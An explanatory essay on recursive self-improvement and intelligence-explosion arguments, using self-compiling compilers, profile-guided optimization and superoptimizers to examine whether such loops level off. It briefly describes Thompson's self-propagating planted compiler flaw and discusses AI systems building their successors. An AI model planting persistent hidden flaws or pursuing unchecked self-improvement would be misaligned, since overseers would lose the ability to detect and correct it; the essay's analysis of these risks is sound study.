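# Recursive self-improvement in AI, and what self-compiling compilers show about an intelligence explosion

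## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and those improvements increase the capacity to make more. An intelligence explosion, which some people hope for and others fear, is very rapid growth in AI capability driven by this process. Researchers disagree about how much of the work an AI must do for the process to count as RSI. They disagree more about whether progress would keep accelerating, slow down or reach a limit. Speed matters for safety because faster improvement leaves people less time to notice and fix problems.

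The idea is about as old as the field. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, traces it to the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name and had self-improvement on its proposed agenda. Alan Turing had already suggested a "child machine" that people could teach until it reached adult intelligence. Hall reports that half a century of consistent failure followed, and that the belief that a system could learn and improve itself indefinitely came to be called the "bootstrap fallacy".

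### Good's argument

Most later writers start from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article that others usually date to 1965, needed only two sentences for the core of his case. Laid out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
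2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

If such a machine can exist, the first three steps are hard to fault. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it designs better than people do, so it should be able to design something better than itself, provided that a better design exists. The fourth step is harder to justify because it requires a long series of improvements that doesn't dwindle, and the third step establishes only one.

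Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability. It designs a successor that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine in this line is better than its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but none ever reaches 120. Good's conclusion therefore depends on a premise he left out, that each step enables a further step at least as large. Growth without a ceiling requires slightly less than this, because gains that shrink slowly enough (10, then 5, then 3.3, then 2.5) also add up without limit, but such growth becomes very slow. Even equal steps at equal intervals give only steady progress, so an explosion requires steps that get bigger or come faster.

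Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to popularize RSI, argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the missing premise is the key issue. It concerns the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much new ability a system gains by using the ability it has to become smarter. He also agrees with Anders Sandberg's complaint that several people had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic or technological growth, but hardly anyone had treated Good's own thesis formally. Economists have since taken up that work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote Good's "unquestionably" and reject it, because an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

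### Seed AI, and getting better at improving

Yudkowsky uses the term "seed AI" for a machine designed to enter such a loop. Its builders would write a modest system rather than a finished mind. The system could change its own architecture as well as learn new facts, and the builders would rely on its self-improvement for most of its eventual intelligence.

Much of the later debate depends on a distinction that came with the term. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, write that self-improvement is recursive, in Yudkowsky's sense, when it expands the system's capacity to improve, and that optimizing performance at a task does not qualify. For example, a chess program might play against itself overnight and adjust the numbers it uses to score positions. By morning it plays better chess, but its procedure for adjusting the numbers hasn't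 changed, and at some point another night of play will improve it very little. If the program had found a better procedure, the second night could have improved it more than the first.

Human history is only partly a case of recursive self-improvement. Writing, universities and computers all make the next discovery easier, but the human brain has changed little in ten thousand years. In Yudkowsky's view, an AI that could rewrite its own thinking would have a feedback loop that people never had, so the slow pace of human progress would be a poor guide to how fast the AI would improve.

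Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, proposed definitions for the whole family of self-improving programs, which Zhang and colleagues present as three levels:

- Self-modification changes a program's code without necessarily making it better at anything. Some computer viruses do this.
- Weak RSI raises performance inside a fixed framework, with diminishing returns.
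- Strong RSI improves the ability to improve.

Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level. That seems right if "system" means a single model running by itself, but it is less clear if it means a company whose engineers use this year's model to build next year's. Much of the current confusion about RSI comes from people having different systems in mind.

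### Competing uses of the term

In its broadest use, RSI means any technology that contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this could apply to almost any technology in human history. Smiths used iron hammers to forge better hammers, and engineers use computers to design computer chips. Readers who argued with Yudkowsky online meant something similar when they replied that humanity, or at least the computer industry, had been improving itself all along. They had a point, but a definition this broad gives no reason to expect anything unusual from AI.

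A narrower use of the term covers AI that speeds up human AI researchers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". Axios called that process recursive self-improvement. Under this use, people may still choose every research question and check every result.

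One month later, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used a much more demanding definition in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They reserved the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that reaching this point is not inevitable. They describe three possible futures. In one, the trend stalls. In another, AI does a large part of the development work while people set the research directions and judge the results. They think the evidence points toward this future, and they expect its efficiency gains to compound. They speak of full recursive self-improvement only in the third, where AI systems build their successors.

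So Anthropic could report signs of RSI in May and deny having reached it in June without contradicting itself. The Axios article already uses the term both ways. It reports signs of faster research, and it also includes a forecast by Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who gave a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. The forecast is about AI replacing researchers, so a reader who misses the change in meaning will mistake evidence that AI helps them for evidence that it has begun to replace them.

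The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term as broadly as he can within AI. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he includes cases where people do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and everything in between. He also counts loops that explode, loops that only multiply the speed of progress, and loops whose gains quickly fade. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use a similarly broad definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind. They expect the largest effects from fully automated research, but they also count an AI that creates or selects better training data for the next generation of models, which they think is plausibly happening already.

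Ord's usage has the advantage of leaving open the disputed question of whether a loop explodes. A definition that includes the explosion, or requires full automation, makes smaller cases hard to discuss. But under Ord's usage, a listener learns very little from "RSI has begun" without also hearing who does the work and whether the gains are growing.

### Why "self" need not mean one program editing its own file

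Ord's definition of recursive self-improvement includes both an AI that rewrites its own code to become more capable and an AI that builds an entirely new system, though the word "self" suggests the former. He reads Good as describing a series of AIs in which the first creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the one before.

With today's language models, building a new system is a more natural route than editing the existing one. A model's abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, and nobody knows how to make a model much cleverer by editing them by hand. But an AI can help to write better training code, pick better data or design a better network. The training run then produces a different model, which may share no weights with the old one. The process is still recursive as long as the system produced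 in one round does some of the improving in the next.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, makes the same point about AI systems that carry out AI research, where improvement "compounds across systems, not within one". When a language-model system does rewrite itself, the most concrete case is a change to its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and control code that surround the model), which can leave the model's weights unchanged.

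### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Chen and colleagues distinguish types of self-improvement mainly by who decides what counts as better, rather than by who does the work. They define bounded self-refinement as improvement against a fixed, external evaluator. For example, a system might revise a piece of code until it passes a given set of tests. The tests do not change, anyone can check the result, and the system has nothing left to gain once every test passes. Open-ended RSI modifies both the system and "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with no fixed external evaluator. They describe bounded refinement as convergent and open-ended improvement as divergent in principle.

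Nearly all of the 1,250 papers study the bounded kind. In most of them, a test, a proof checker or a learned judge supplies the signal automatically, and people audit the outcome. These findings cover only published research. One would expect the most advanced loops to be inside the leading AI companies, and Chen and colleagues concede that they can observe the work there only through what those companies choose to publish.

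Their line is in a slightly different place from Yudkowsky's. Consider a laboratory whose AI keeps getting better at finding ways to cut the cost of training a model to a set level of ability. The case looks bounded because the measure is fixed and external, but it is also recursive in Yudkowsky's sense because the process of improvement is itself improving. The fixed measure suggests that the gains have a limit, since no training run can cost less than nothing, but it doesn't show how far away that limit is. If the limit is distant, a bounded loop could still change a great deal before it stopped.

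### Four terms that do not imply one another

Cunningham and colleagues found the term RSI used so inconsistently that they set it aside for their main question and defined four narrower terms: feedback loop, R&D automatability, self-sustaining acceleration and intelligence explosion. People often assume that each of these implies the next.

A system has a feedback loop when its outputs later become its inputs. AI has had feedback loops for a long time, as have most technologies. For example, chip designers run their design software on the previous generation of chips, but designing the new chips is still far from automatic and requires human engineers.

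R&D automatability is the point at which AI can autonomously make technological improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, at an equal cost. The definition concerns only what is possible, so companies might still employ people because of regulation or slow adoption. Automatability also does not guarantee faster progress. If a laboratory replaced each researcher with an AI that did the same work for the same money, research would at first continue at the same pace. It would speed up later only if discoveries improved the AI researchers faster than the remaining discoveries became harder to make.

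The economists call that further condition self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute (the computing power used for training). A fixed staff of human researchers with steadily better AI tools could in principle meet this condition, while a fully automated laboratory that had run short of good ideas would not. So what Favaro and Clark call recursive self-improvement can occur without self-sustaining acceleration, and vice versa.

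In the strict sense used by Cunningham and colleagues, an intelligence explosion means that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Growth can accelerate without doing this. If capability grew by 10 percent in the first year, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on, growth would speed up forever, but capability would still be finite on every date. Acceleration can also end when some input runs short. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. People who use such models expect actual capability to depart from the curve before then, perhaps after an enormous rise. Outside this technical literature, "intelligence explosion" usually means just the enormous rise.

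### A program that already works on itself

Much of this concerns machines that do not exist yet, but compilers already exist and have a loop of their own. Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as C. A processor runs machine code, which consists of numbers that represent small operations, such as adding two values or fetching one from memory. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code. An optimizing compiler also makes the machine code faster or smaller without changing what it computes. For example, if the source code multiplies 60 by 60 by 24 every time it needs the number of seconds in a day, the compiler can do the multiplication once, during translation, and put 86,400 in the machine code.

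A compiler is a program, so programmers can write it in the same language it translates and then use it to compile its own source code. *Compiler Quest*, an online account of building a compiler from almost nothing, starts with one "whose only redeeming quality is that it can build itself". The programmer adds a small feature and compiles the new version with the old one. Each feature makes the next easier to write, so the process is a feedback loop, though a person supplies every idea.

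An optimizing compiler seems to go further. It is a program that improves programs, so it can speed itself up. This looks a lot like Good's argument with "program" in place of "machine". Yet programmers routinely compile a compiler with itself, and this has never led to runaway improvement. Yudkowsky, who thinks that a self-improving AI probably would lead to it, raised the compiler example in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He likened the self-optimizing compiler to an investor who buys a single bond and never reinvests the interest, because it speeds itself up once and makes no further improvements. Why does it stop there, and would the same thing stop an AI that could invent optimizations its developers had never thought of?

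## How a compiler compiles itself

Suppose someone designs a programming language and writes a compiler for it in that same language. A processor can't run this compiler until some compiler has translated its source code. The only compiler for the new language is the one that needs translating, so the first step seems impossible.

A compiler written in the language it compiles needs another compiler to compile it the first time. Programmers solve this problem by bootstrapping, which means compiling the new compiler with some other compiler, even a crude one, and then using the new compiler to compile itself.

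In 1958 the US Navy Electronics Laboratory made a compiler that could compile itself for NELIAC, a language conceived by the computer scientist Harry Huskey. Programmers first wrote a simplified compiler in assembly language, which has a short name for each of the processor's operations and needs only a simple translator. They then rewrote the compiler in NELIAC and used the assembly version to translate it. Finally, the new compiler translated its own source code, and the programmers no longer needed the assembly version.

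Other starting points work too. In 1962 Tim Hart and Mike Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for the language Lisp in Lisp. They first ran it through an interpreter, a program that carries out source code directly instead of translating it. Douglas McIlroy wrote a tool for building compilers in the tool's own language and did the first translation by hand, working through his program on paper and typing in the result.

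Once the first version of a compiler has been compiled, each version can compile the next. But when programmers add a feature to the language, they can't use it in the compiler's own source code until they have a compiler executable (the finished machine-code file) that supports it.

### Three builds from one source

GCC, the GNU Compiler Collection, is a widely used free compiler for C and several other languages. According to GCC's *Makefile Targets*, a page of the project's documentation, a standard build compiles GCC three times. Call the source code S and the compiler already on the machine C0. The build then runs as follows:

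1. C0 compiles S, which gives a new compiler, C1.
2. C1 compiles S, which gives C2.
3. C2 compiles S, which gives C3.

The three results can differ even though S stays the same between the steps. A compiler's source code determines the machine code it produces for a given program, but how fast it produces that code depends on both its source code and the compiler that translated it. C1 therefore translates programs exactly as S specifies, but its speed depends partly on how well C0 translated S.

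For example, suppose that S contains the optimization from the previous section, which does a multiplication once, during translation, and that C0 lacks it. Suppose also that S has a line that multiplies 64 by 1,024 to get the size of a block of memory. C0 translates that line literally, so C1 repeats the multiplication every time it reaches the line. But C1 contains the optimization, so when it compiles S, it works out the answer once and puts 65,536 in C2, which doesn't have to multiply. C2 applies the same optimization to the same line and puts the same number in C3.

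In an invented example, C1 takes 10 minutes to compile S, while C2 and C3 each take 8 minutes to produce the same output. Making C2 takes one 10-minute run of C1. C2 then saves 2 minutes on every job of that size, so five jobs recover the build time. Making C3 takes another 8 minutes and saves nothing, because C3 is a copy of C2, and so would be the result of any further round.

C2 isn't always faster than C1. If C0 optimizes as well as S does, C2 will run no faster, and if C0 optimizes better, C2 will be slower. A hobbyist who compiles a simple homemade compiler with GCC, and then with itself, should expect the second version to be slower, because GCC has many optimizations that the homemade compiler lacks. GCC's installation manual recommends the full three-stage build because it tests the compiler more thoroughly, and says only that the result "could also have better performance".

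### The third build as a test

The third build is a useful test because engineers know in advance what it should produce. C1 and C2 are different files, but both carry out the instructions in S, so they should produce the same output from the same input. C1 compiles S into C2, and C2 compiles S into C3, so C2 and C3 should be identical.

This reasoning requires the compiler to be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. A compiler that wrote the time of day into its output would fail the test even if it had no other fault. Engineers must also use the same settings for both builds. LLVM's *Advanced Build Configurations* describes the same three-stage test for Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler, in which the last two compilers should match bit for bit. GCC's usual comparison is slightly looser. It builds C2 without debugging information, which helps programmers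 trace faults, and removes that information from the C3 files before comparing them. This also checks that asking for debugging information doesn't change the code that runs.

If the files differ, C2 has probably compiled GCC incorrectly, which GCC's manual describes as a potentially serious bug. The fault can also lie in the original compiler. If C0 mistranslated part of S, C1 may not behave as S specifies, and its mistakes can affect C2. GCC offers a four-stage build as one way to work around this, since the output may stop changing after an extra round of compilation.

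Engineers who only want a fast compiler can skip the test. According to LLVM's documentation, Apple builds its version of Clang in two stages. It uses the first compiler only to build the second, fully optimized one that goes to users, so Apple balances how well the first compiler runs against how long it takes to build.

A match between C2 and C3 doesn't prove that the compiler is correct. If S never uses some feature of the language, the compiler could translate that feature wrongly and still reproduce itself perfectly. Engineers therefore test the compiler on other programs.

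Self-compilation can also pass on something that is no longer in the source code. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) gave the example of making a C compiler recognize "\v" as a vertical tab, whose character code is 11. He first wrote the number 11 into the compiler's source code and compiled it. The new executable could translate "\v", so he could then replace the number in the source code with "\v" itself. The number was no longer in the source code, but each executable passed it on to the next. Thompson called this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen". He then showed that a deliberately planted security flaw could persist in the same way, because the executable would put it back each time someone compiled a clean copy of the source code. Comparing C2 with C3 would not reveal such a flaw, because both would contain it. So the source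 code determines what a compiler does only if the earlier compiler adds nothing of its own, and a loop that improves a program can also preserve a fault in it.

### How much faster real compilers become

The speed-up from plain self-compilation depends so much on the starting compiler that no single figure describes it. The Rust compiler, rustc, for example, uses LLVM to generate machine code, and the project compiles that copy of LLVM with a separate, existing version of LLVM. When the project updated the existing version from 13.0.0 to 14.0.2, the better C0 produced a better C1 from the same source code. *Speeding up the Rust compiler without changing its code* (2022), by one of rustc's contributors, reports that rustc's peak memory use fell by 4.75 percent on average and by 12.34 percent in the best case, though its speed hardly changed.

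Engineers can also build the compiler with stronger optimizations, such as link-time optimization, which lets a compiler optimize across a program's files rather than one file at a time. In *Compiler speed (vanilla vs. LTO, PGO and LTO+PGO)*, a March 2013 GCC mailing-list discussion, a user tested link-time optimization on GCC 4.8.0. The resulting compiler built the Firefox browser only about 2 percent faster than an ordinary bootstrapped GCC, and the user found no clear difference when building the kernel, the core of an operating system.

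Profile-guided optimization (PGO) has usually helped more. A compiler can't tell from source code alone which parts of a program will run most often. A few lines that handle a rare error may look just as important as a few lines that run millions of times. With PGO, engineers collect this information from actual runs:

1. They build a version of the program with added counters, which record how often each part runs and which way each decision goes.
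2. They run that version on typical work and save the counts, called a profile.
3. They compile the program again, and the compiler uses the profile to decide what to optimize and where to place it in memory.

A compiler's own source code is a convenient typical workload for it. One of GCC's build options builds a compiler with counters, has that compiler compile GCC, and then uses the counts to build the final version.

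The GCC manual reports a gain of about 7 percent when compiling C programs, based on experiments with GCC 3.3, released in 2003. The 2013 mailing-list test of GCC 4.8.0 found about 10 percent. For Clang, LLVM cites users' reports that PGO can cut compile time by 20 percent. These figures come from different programs and machines, so they show the rough size of the gain but can't establish which compiler benefits most.

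Woerister (2020), in *Exploring PGO for the Rust compiler*, tested profile-guided optimization (PGO) on both rustc's own Rust code and the LLVM code it relies on. The compiler executed only about 5 percent fewer instructions, which disappointed him at first, but builds of real programs finished 10 to 16 percent sooner when he measured elapsed time over 20 repetitions. He used a single computer and warned that another processor might give quite different numbers. The Rust project later applied PGO to the compiler it distributes for Windows, and *Announcing Rust 1.64.0* (Rust Blog, 2022) reported improvements of 10 to 20 percent.

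Woerister suggested that time fell more than the instruction count because the processor was making better use of its instruction cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used machine code. If a program's busiest parts lie far apart, the processor often has to wait while it fetches code from slower memory. LLVM's *Optimizing Clang* provides some support for this explanation. It reports a test on Clang 7 (2018) of BOLT, a tool that uses a profile to rearrange a finished executable. BOLT left the number of executed instructions almost unchanged, but the processor failed to find code in the cache less often, with failures falling from 22 to 15 per thousand instructions.

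The same tests give one of the clearest measurements of a compiler building itself. On a 48-core machine, the time that Clang 7 took to build Clang fell with each added method:

| How engineers had built the Clang 7 compiler | Time it took to build Clang |
|---|---|
| Without PGO or link-time optimization | 253.32 seconds |
| With PGO and link-time optimization | 202.72 seconds |
| With PGO, link-time optimization and BOLT | 180.11 seconds |

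Together the methods cut the time by about 29 percent. Part of this gain is specific to the task, because the engineers had collected their profiles while Clang was building Clang. When they used the compiler to build a database program, BOLT cut the time from 136.06 to 126.10 seconds, or about 7 percent, compared with about 11 percent on Clang itself. Adding a profile from the database build cut the time to 124.74 seconds. The Rust contributor noticed a similar problem after updating the profiling programs, which then matched the programs used to measure rustc's speed and made the improvement partly "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

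Achieving these gains also makes the compiler slower to build. Woerister found that PGO almost tripled the time needed to build rustc, so at first he doubted it was worthwhile. By early 2022 the official Linux build took about an hour and a half and compiled LLVM three times. BOLT, added later that year, lengthened the build by another 15 to 20 minutes. The extra time can still be worthwhile for a project with many users, since it is spent only once per release and every user gets the faster compiler.

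People also had to find the improvements. The Rust contributor wondered why the build collected LLVM's profile from just one library, and tried collecting it from a wider range of programs. Rustc then executed 2.48 percent fewer instructions on average. A colleague noticed that copies of rustc running at the same time sometimes overwrote one another's profile data. Giving each copy its own file saved another 0.34 percent, and a similar fix for LLVM saved 0.63 percent.

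## Why repeated self-compilation stops helping

The engineers who sped up Clang and rustc did so by changing the source code or the way they built it. Running the finished compiler on the same source code once more would have added nothing. Yudkowsky explained why in November 2008, in a blog post called *Recursion, Magic*. His argument runs:

1. An optimizing compiler must not change what a program computes, so the optimized program has to give the same output as before for every input.
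2. A compiler is a program whose input is source code and whose output is machine code.
3. So when a compiler optimizes itself, the new copy must turn any given source code into the same machine code as the old copy did, only sooner.
4. The new copy therefore chooses the same optimizations as the old one.

The compiler's changes to itself, he concluded, "do not improve its ability to improve itself".

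The same reasoning explains why C2 and C3 match in GCC's three-stage build. C2 is a fixed point, which means that repeating the process that produced it gives the same result.

A compiler that chose better optimizations would produce different machine code from the same source. Recursive self-improvement would need this kind of change. But a compiler must treat its own choice of optimizations as part of what its source code S computes, so it cannot change that choice without breaking the rule in step 1, which makes compilers safe to use.

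### The exception, and where 25 percent comes from

Yudkowsky then pointed out a flaw in his own argument. A compiler could search for optimizations instead of working through a fixed list, and there might be far more possibilities than it had time to try. If it searched for an hour and used the best it found, a faster copy would try more possibilities in the same hour and might find optimizations the first copy missed. Its output would then differ from the first copy's, and the loop could continue.

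He doubted that this would achieve much. If the first pass made the compiler 20 percent faster, he wrote, the second would make it 24 percent faster than the original and the third 24.8 percent, and the total would never exceed 25 percent. He didn't show his working, but a simple rule gives the same numbers. Let x be the compiler's speed compared with the original copy, so that x starts at 1. Then:

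x(next) = 1 + k × x

The 1 is the speed of the original copy. The other term, k × x, is the gain from an hour of searching, which is proportional to the speed of the compiler that does the search. Each pass starts again from the same source code, so its gain replaces the previous gain instead of adding to it. The number k is the gain per cycle, meaning how much further improvement one unit of improvement produces in the next round. With k = 0.2:

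- The first pass gives 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.20.
- The second gives 1 + 0.2 × 1.20 = 1.24.
- The third gives 1 + 0.2 × 1.24 = 1.248.

Each increase is a fifth of the one before, so k = 0.2. The speed x reaches its limit when another pass no longer changes it. At that point x = 1 + k × x, which gives x = 1/(1 − k), or 1.25. The searching compiler also reaches a fixed point, but it takes more rounds.

Other values of k lead to very different results:

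| k | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.248 | 1.2496 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | none |

When k = 1, every pass adds the same amount, so the speed rises steadily without limit. If k is greater than 1, each pass adds more than the last, and because every pass takes an hour, the growth is roughly exponential.

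The total gain can be large even when k is below 1. With k = 0.9 the limit is 10, so the loop would make the compiler almost ten times as fast before its speed leveled off.

Yudkowsky also applied k to human tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, hoped that a team could build tools that would help it build better tools. Yudkowsky supposed that a computer gave people a 10 percent advantage on some problems and no help with much of their other work. On that view, k was below 1, and building better computers still took a great deal of human labor. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the 10 percent figure in the comments.

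The 20 percent figure for the compiler was also only an illustration. The arithmetic shows what follows if k is 0.2, but it can't be used to find k for a real compiler. Yudkowsky also assumed that optimization is linear, so that twice as much searching finds twice as much speed, and he called this assumption unrealistic.

Searches usually find the easy improvements first. Suppose instead that the original compiler finds a 20 percent gain, and that each tenfold increase in searching adds another 20 percentage points. After the first pass the compiler is 1.2 times as fast, so it searches 1.2 times as many possibilities, which adds only 1.6 points. Its speed goes from 1.200 to 1.216 to 1.217, then barely changes. With returns like these, the loop levels off however large the first gain is. If each discovery instead made later ones easier to find, the linear sum could be too pessimistic. The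 outcome therefore depends on how real searches behave.

### Why the fixed point isn't the best compiler

When C3 matches C2, the compiler has stopped changing, but it may still be a bad compiler. One with no optimizations would pass the same test. *Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) notes that LLVM applies its existing optimizations in a fixed order and then stops, even if another round would find more. Two copies of Clang stop at the same point, so they still match.

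No compiler can be perfect. Computer scientists call this the full employment theorem for compiler writers, because it means that compiler writers will never run out of work. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a tester existed, someone could write a program that used the tester to predict whether the program itself would stop, and then did the opposite, so the tester would be wrong about that program.

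A perfect compiler would always produce the shortest machine code with the right behavior. Suppose it compiles a program that takes no input and prints nothing. If the program runs forever, its shortest equivalent is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. If the program stops, the compiler must produce something else. Anyone could therefore solve the halting problem by compiling a program and looking at the result. Solving the halting problem is impossible, so a perfect compiler cannot exist.

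Every correct compiler can therefore be improved. It leaves at least one program longer than necessary, and a programmer who knew the shorter version could add a special rule for that program. The new compiler would do better on that program and no worse on any other, and it could be improved in the same way, without end. But the proof doesn't show which program to look at, and the improvements might be tiny or might apply only to programs that nobody wants to run. The proof also assumes unlimited memory. On a machine with limited memory, a perfect compiler is possible in principle but would take far too long to be useful.

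The theorem is about all programs at once. Any single program, including the compiler's own source code S, has a shortest equivalent, and for any particular job there is a minimum number of steps in which an equivalent program can do it. So even a perfect optimizer could speed up S by only a limited amount if it had to preserve what S computes. Better compilers always exist, but getting past that limit would require changing S, and compiling S doesn't change it.

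### Compilers that search

Superoptimizers are the closest existing programs to Yudkowsky's exception. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (2026) contrasts them with ordinary compilers, which apply a fixed set of transformations. A superoptimizer searches possible programs for better code that does the same job.

Massalin introduced the name in *Superoptimizer* (1987), which describes a program that tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on until it found one that matched the original. One test was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time used nine instructions, clever programmers could manage with six, and the search found a version with four. That version read the number's sign from the carry bit, which the processor sets when the result of an addition is too large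 to fit, and used no comparisons or jumps.

Most of the work in such a search goes into checking candidates. Massalin's first version used logic to prove that two programs were equivalent, but it checked only about 40 candidates per second and was practical only for programs of up to 3 instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few chosen inputs, such as −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminated most of the wrong ones. Massalin checked the survivors by hand. This version tested 50,000 candidates per second and skipped sequences that could not be part of a shortest program. It could find programs of 12 instructions, but that took several hours.

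So a search that was 1,250 times as fast, and that also skipped many candidates, extended the limit by only about nine instructions. This is because the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length of the program. If each extra instruction multiplies the number of candidates by ten, the compiler must be ten times as fast to search one instruction further in the same time. A compiler that had made itself 20 percent faster could search hardly any further. For exhaustive search, the linear assumption therefore greatly overstates the benefit of a faster compiler.

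Random search can handle longer programs. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, which makes random changes to a piece of machine code and scores each version on how closely its outputs match the original's and how fast it should run. STOKE always keeps a change that improves the score, and it sometimes keeps one that worsens it, because good code may be reachable only through worse code. A separate checker then tries to prove that the best candidates are equivalent to the original.

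Schkufza and colleagues tried STOKE on a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. STOKE's version ran 1.6 times as fast as the code GCC produced with full optimization, and slightly faster than code experts had written by hand. GCC had split one large multiplication into four smaller ones, whereas STOKE used a single processor instruction for the whole multiplication. The researchers believed that this was the fastest possible version for that type of processor. If they were right, running STOKE for longer would not have made the routine any faster.

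The 1.6 figure can't be used as the value of k for a whole compiler, because STOKE worked only on code without loops, and Clang and LLVM together contain nearly three million lines of C++.

More recent work can handle loops, but without proof that the new code is equivalent to the old. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to rewrite GCC's output. They tested it on 200 programs from a collection of programming-contest entries, which averaged 130 lines of assembly. The rewritten programs ran on average 1.46 times as fast as GCC's most optimized versions. The rewritten code passed every test for 95 percent of the programs, and the average counts the rest as no speed-up. The researchers relied on tests because no method can decide in every case whether two programs are equivalent. Relying on tests would be a serious weakness in a self-compiling compiler,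 which can pass its faults on to its successors.

Souper provides the most direct evidence, because its developers, Sasnauskas and colleagues, used it to build the LLVM compiler. It looks for simpler ways to calculate the values in a program and uses a solver, a program that searches for proofs, to confirm that each replacement is correct. If the solver takes too long, Souper stops it and moves on, so this is a search with a time limit, as in Yudkowsky's exception. While building LLVM, Souper found about 7,900 different optimizations and applied them 85,000 times.

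The resulting Clang was 4.4 percent smaller, but it compiled C++ programs about 2 percent more slowly. The researchers couldn't explain the slowdown, and earlier versions of Souper had produced speed-ups. Taken at face value, the result makes k about −0.02, so the new compiler would have slightly less time to search than the old one. The first build took 88 minutes with Souper and 13 minutes without it, and the solver accounted for most of the difference. Even if Souper had made Clang much faster, most of the search would have taken just as long unless someone had also sped up the solver.

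Souper was useful as a source of ideas for programmers. Each optimization it found was specific, often to a single number, so a programmer had to work out the general rule behind it. The researchers did this for 40 of them and added the rules to Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler, which required two new kinds of program analysis. The new rules made Windows 10 about 0.02 percent smaller. LLVM's developers also adopted some of Souper's suggestions, and each one they adopted left Souper with less to find.

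### How much people have added

People can write new optimizations into S, which self-compilation can't do, but their progress has been slow. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke, that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He assumed that optimization made programs about four times as fast and that research had been going on for about 36 years, which gives two doublings of 18 years each. He chose these convenient numbers to echo the popular version of Moore's law, in which hardware doubles in speed every 18 months.

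*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the estimate by comparing standard programs with and without optimization. Optimization made ordinary programs, which mostly work with whole numbers, 3.3 times as fast on average. It made scientific programs, which do a lot of arithmetic with decimals, 8.1 times as fast on average, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 17.3. Over 45 years of research, these gains came to about 2.8 percent a year for ordinary programs and 4.9 percent for scientific ones. Hardware was then improving by about 60 percent a year.

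The comparison is somewhat unfair to compilers. Scott acknowledges that one of the compilers did some optimization even with the setting off, which made the measured gain smaller. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) mentions another objection, that some optimizations eventually move from compilers into hardware and then count as hardware improvements.

A 2022 blog post, *On Proebsting's Law*, which has the same title as Scott's earlier paper, compared LLVM 2.7 (2010) with LLVM 11 (2020). On most tests, the newer version produced code that ran 10 to 20 percent faster. The author joked that the doubling time should now be 50 years. The comparison took an evening and covered a single library, which its programmers had already tuned carefully by hand, so other code might have gained more.

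In the same test, LLVM 11 also took about twice as long to compile optimized code. Yudkowsky's exception requires a better optimizer to also be faster, so that it can search more in the next round, but here the better optimizer was much slower. If LLVM 11 sped itself up by 10 to 20 percent, it would recover only a small part of the time its extra optimizations add.

Progress has been slow, but large improvements remain to be found, at least in small programs. STOKE and SuperCoder both produced code that ran about one and a half times as fast as GCC's on the programs they could handle. Such improvements have been hard to turn into general rules that a compiler can apply quickly and safely to any program.

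### What a self-improving compiler would need

A compiler that kept improving itself would need a goal beyond preserving what a program does. An ordinary compiler only has to translate a program correctly and apply its optimizations. This is true even when the program is itself a compiler, so the result doesn't have to be better at optimizing. Superoptimizers go further by searching for the fastest or shortest code they can find, but that code must still do exactly what the original did.

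If the compiler were free to change its own optimizations, it would have to judge whether the new design was better. Engineers do this by building both versions, compiling many programs with each and timing the results. A superoptimizer scores only one piece of code at a time, and its score can be misleading. For example, Souper replaced calculations with constants, which should have made Clang faster, but Clang became slower. Souper also proposed a replacement that saved an instruction, but LLVM's developers had chosen the longer form on purpose, and LLVM would have changed the replacement back.

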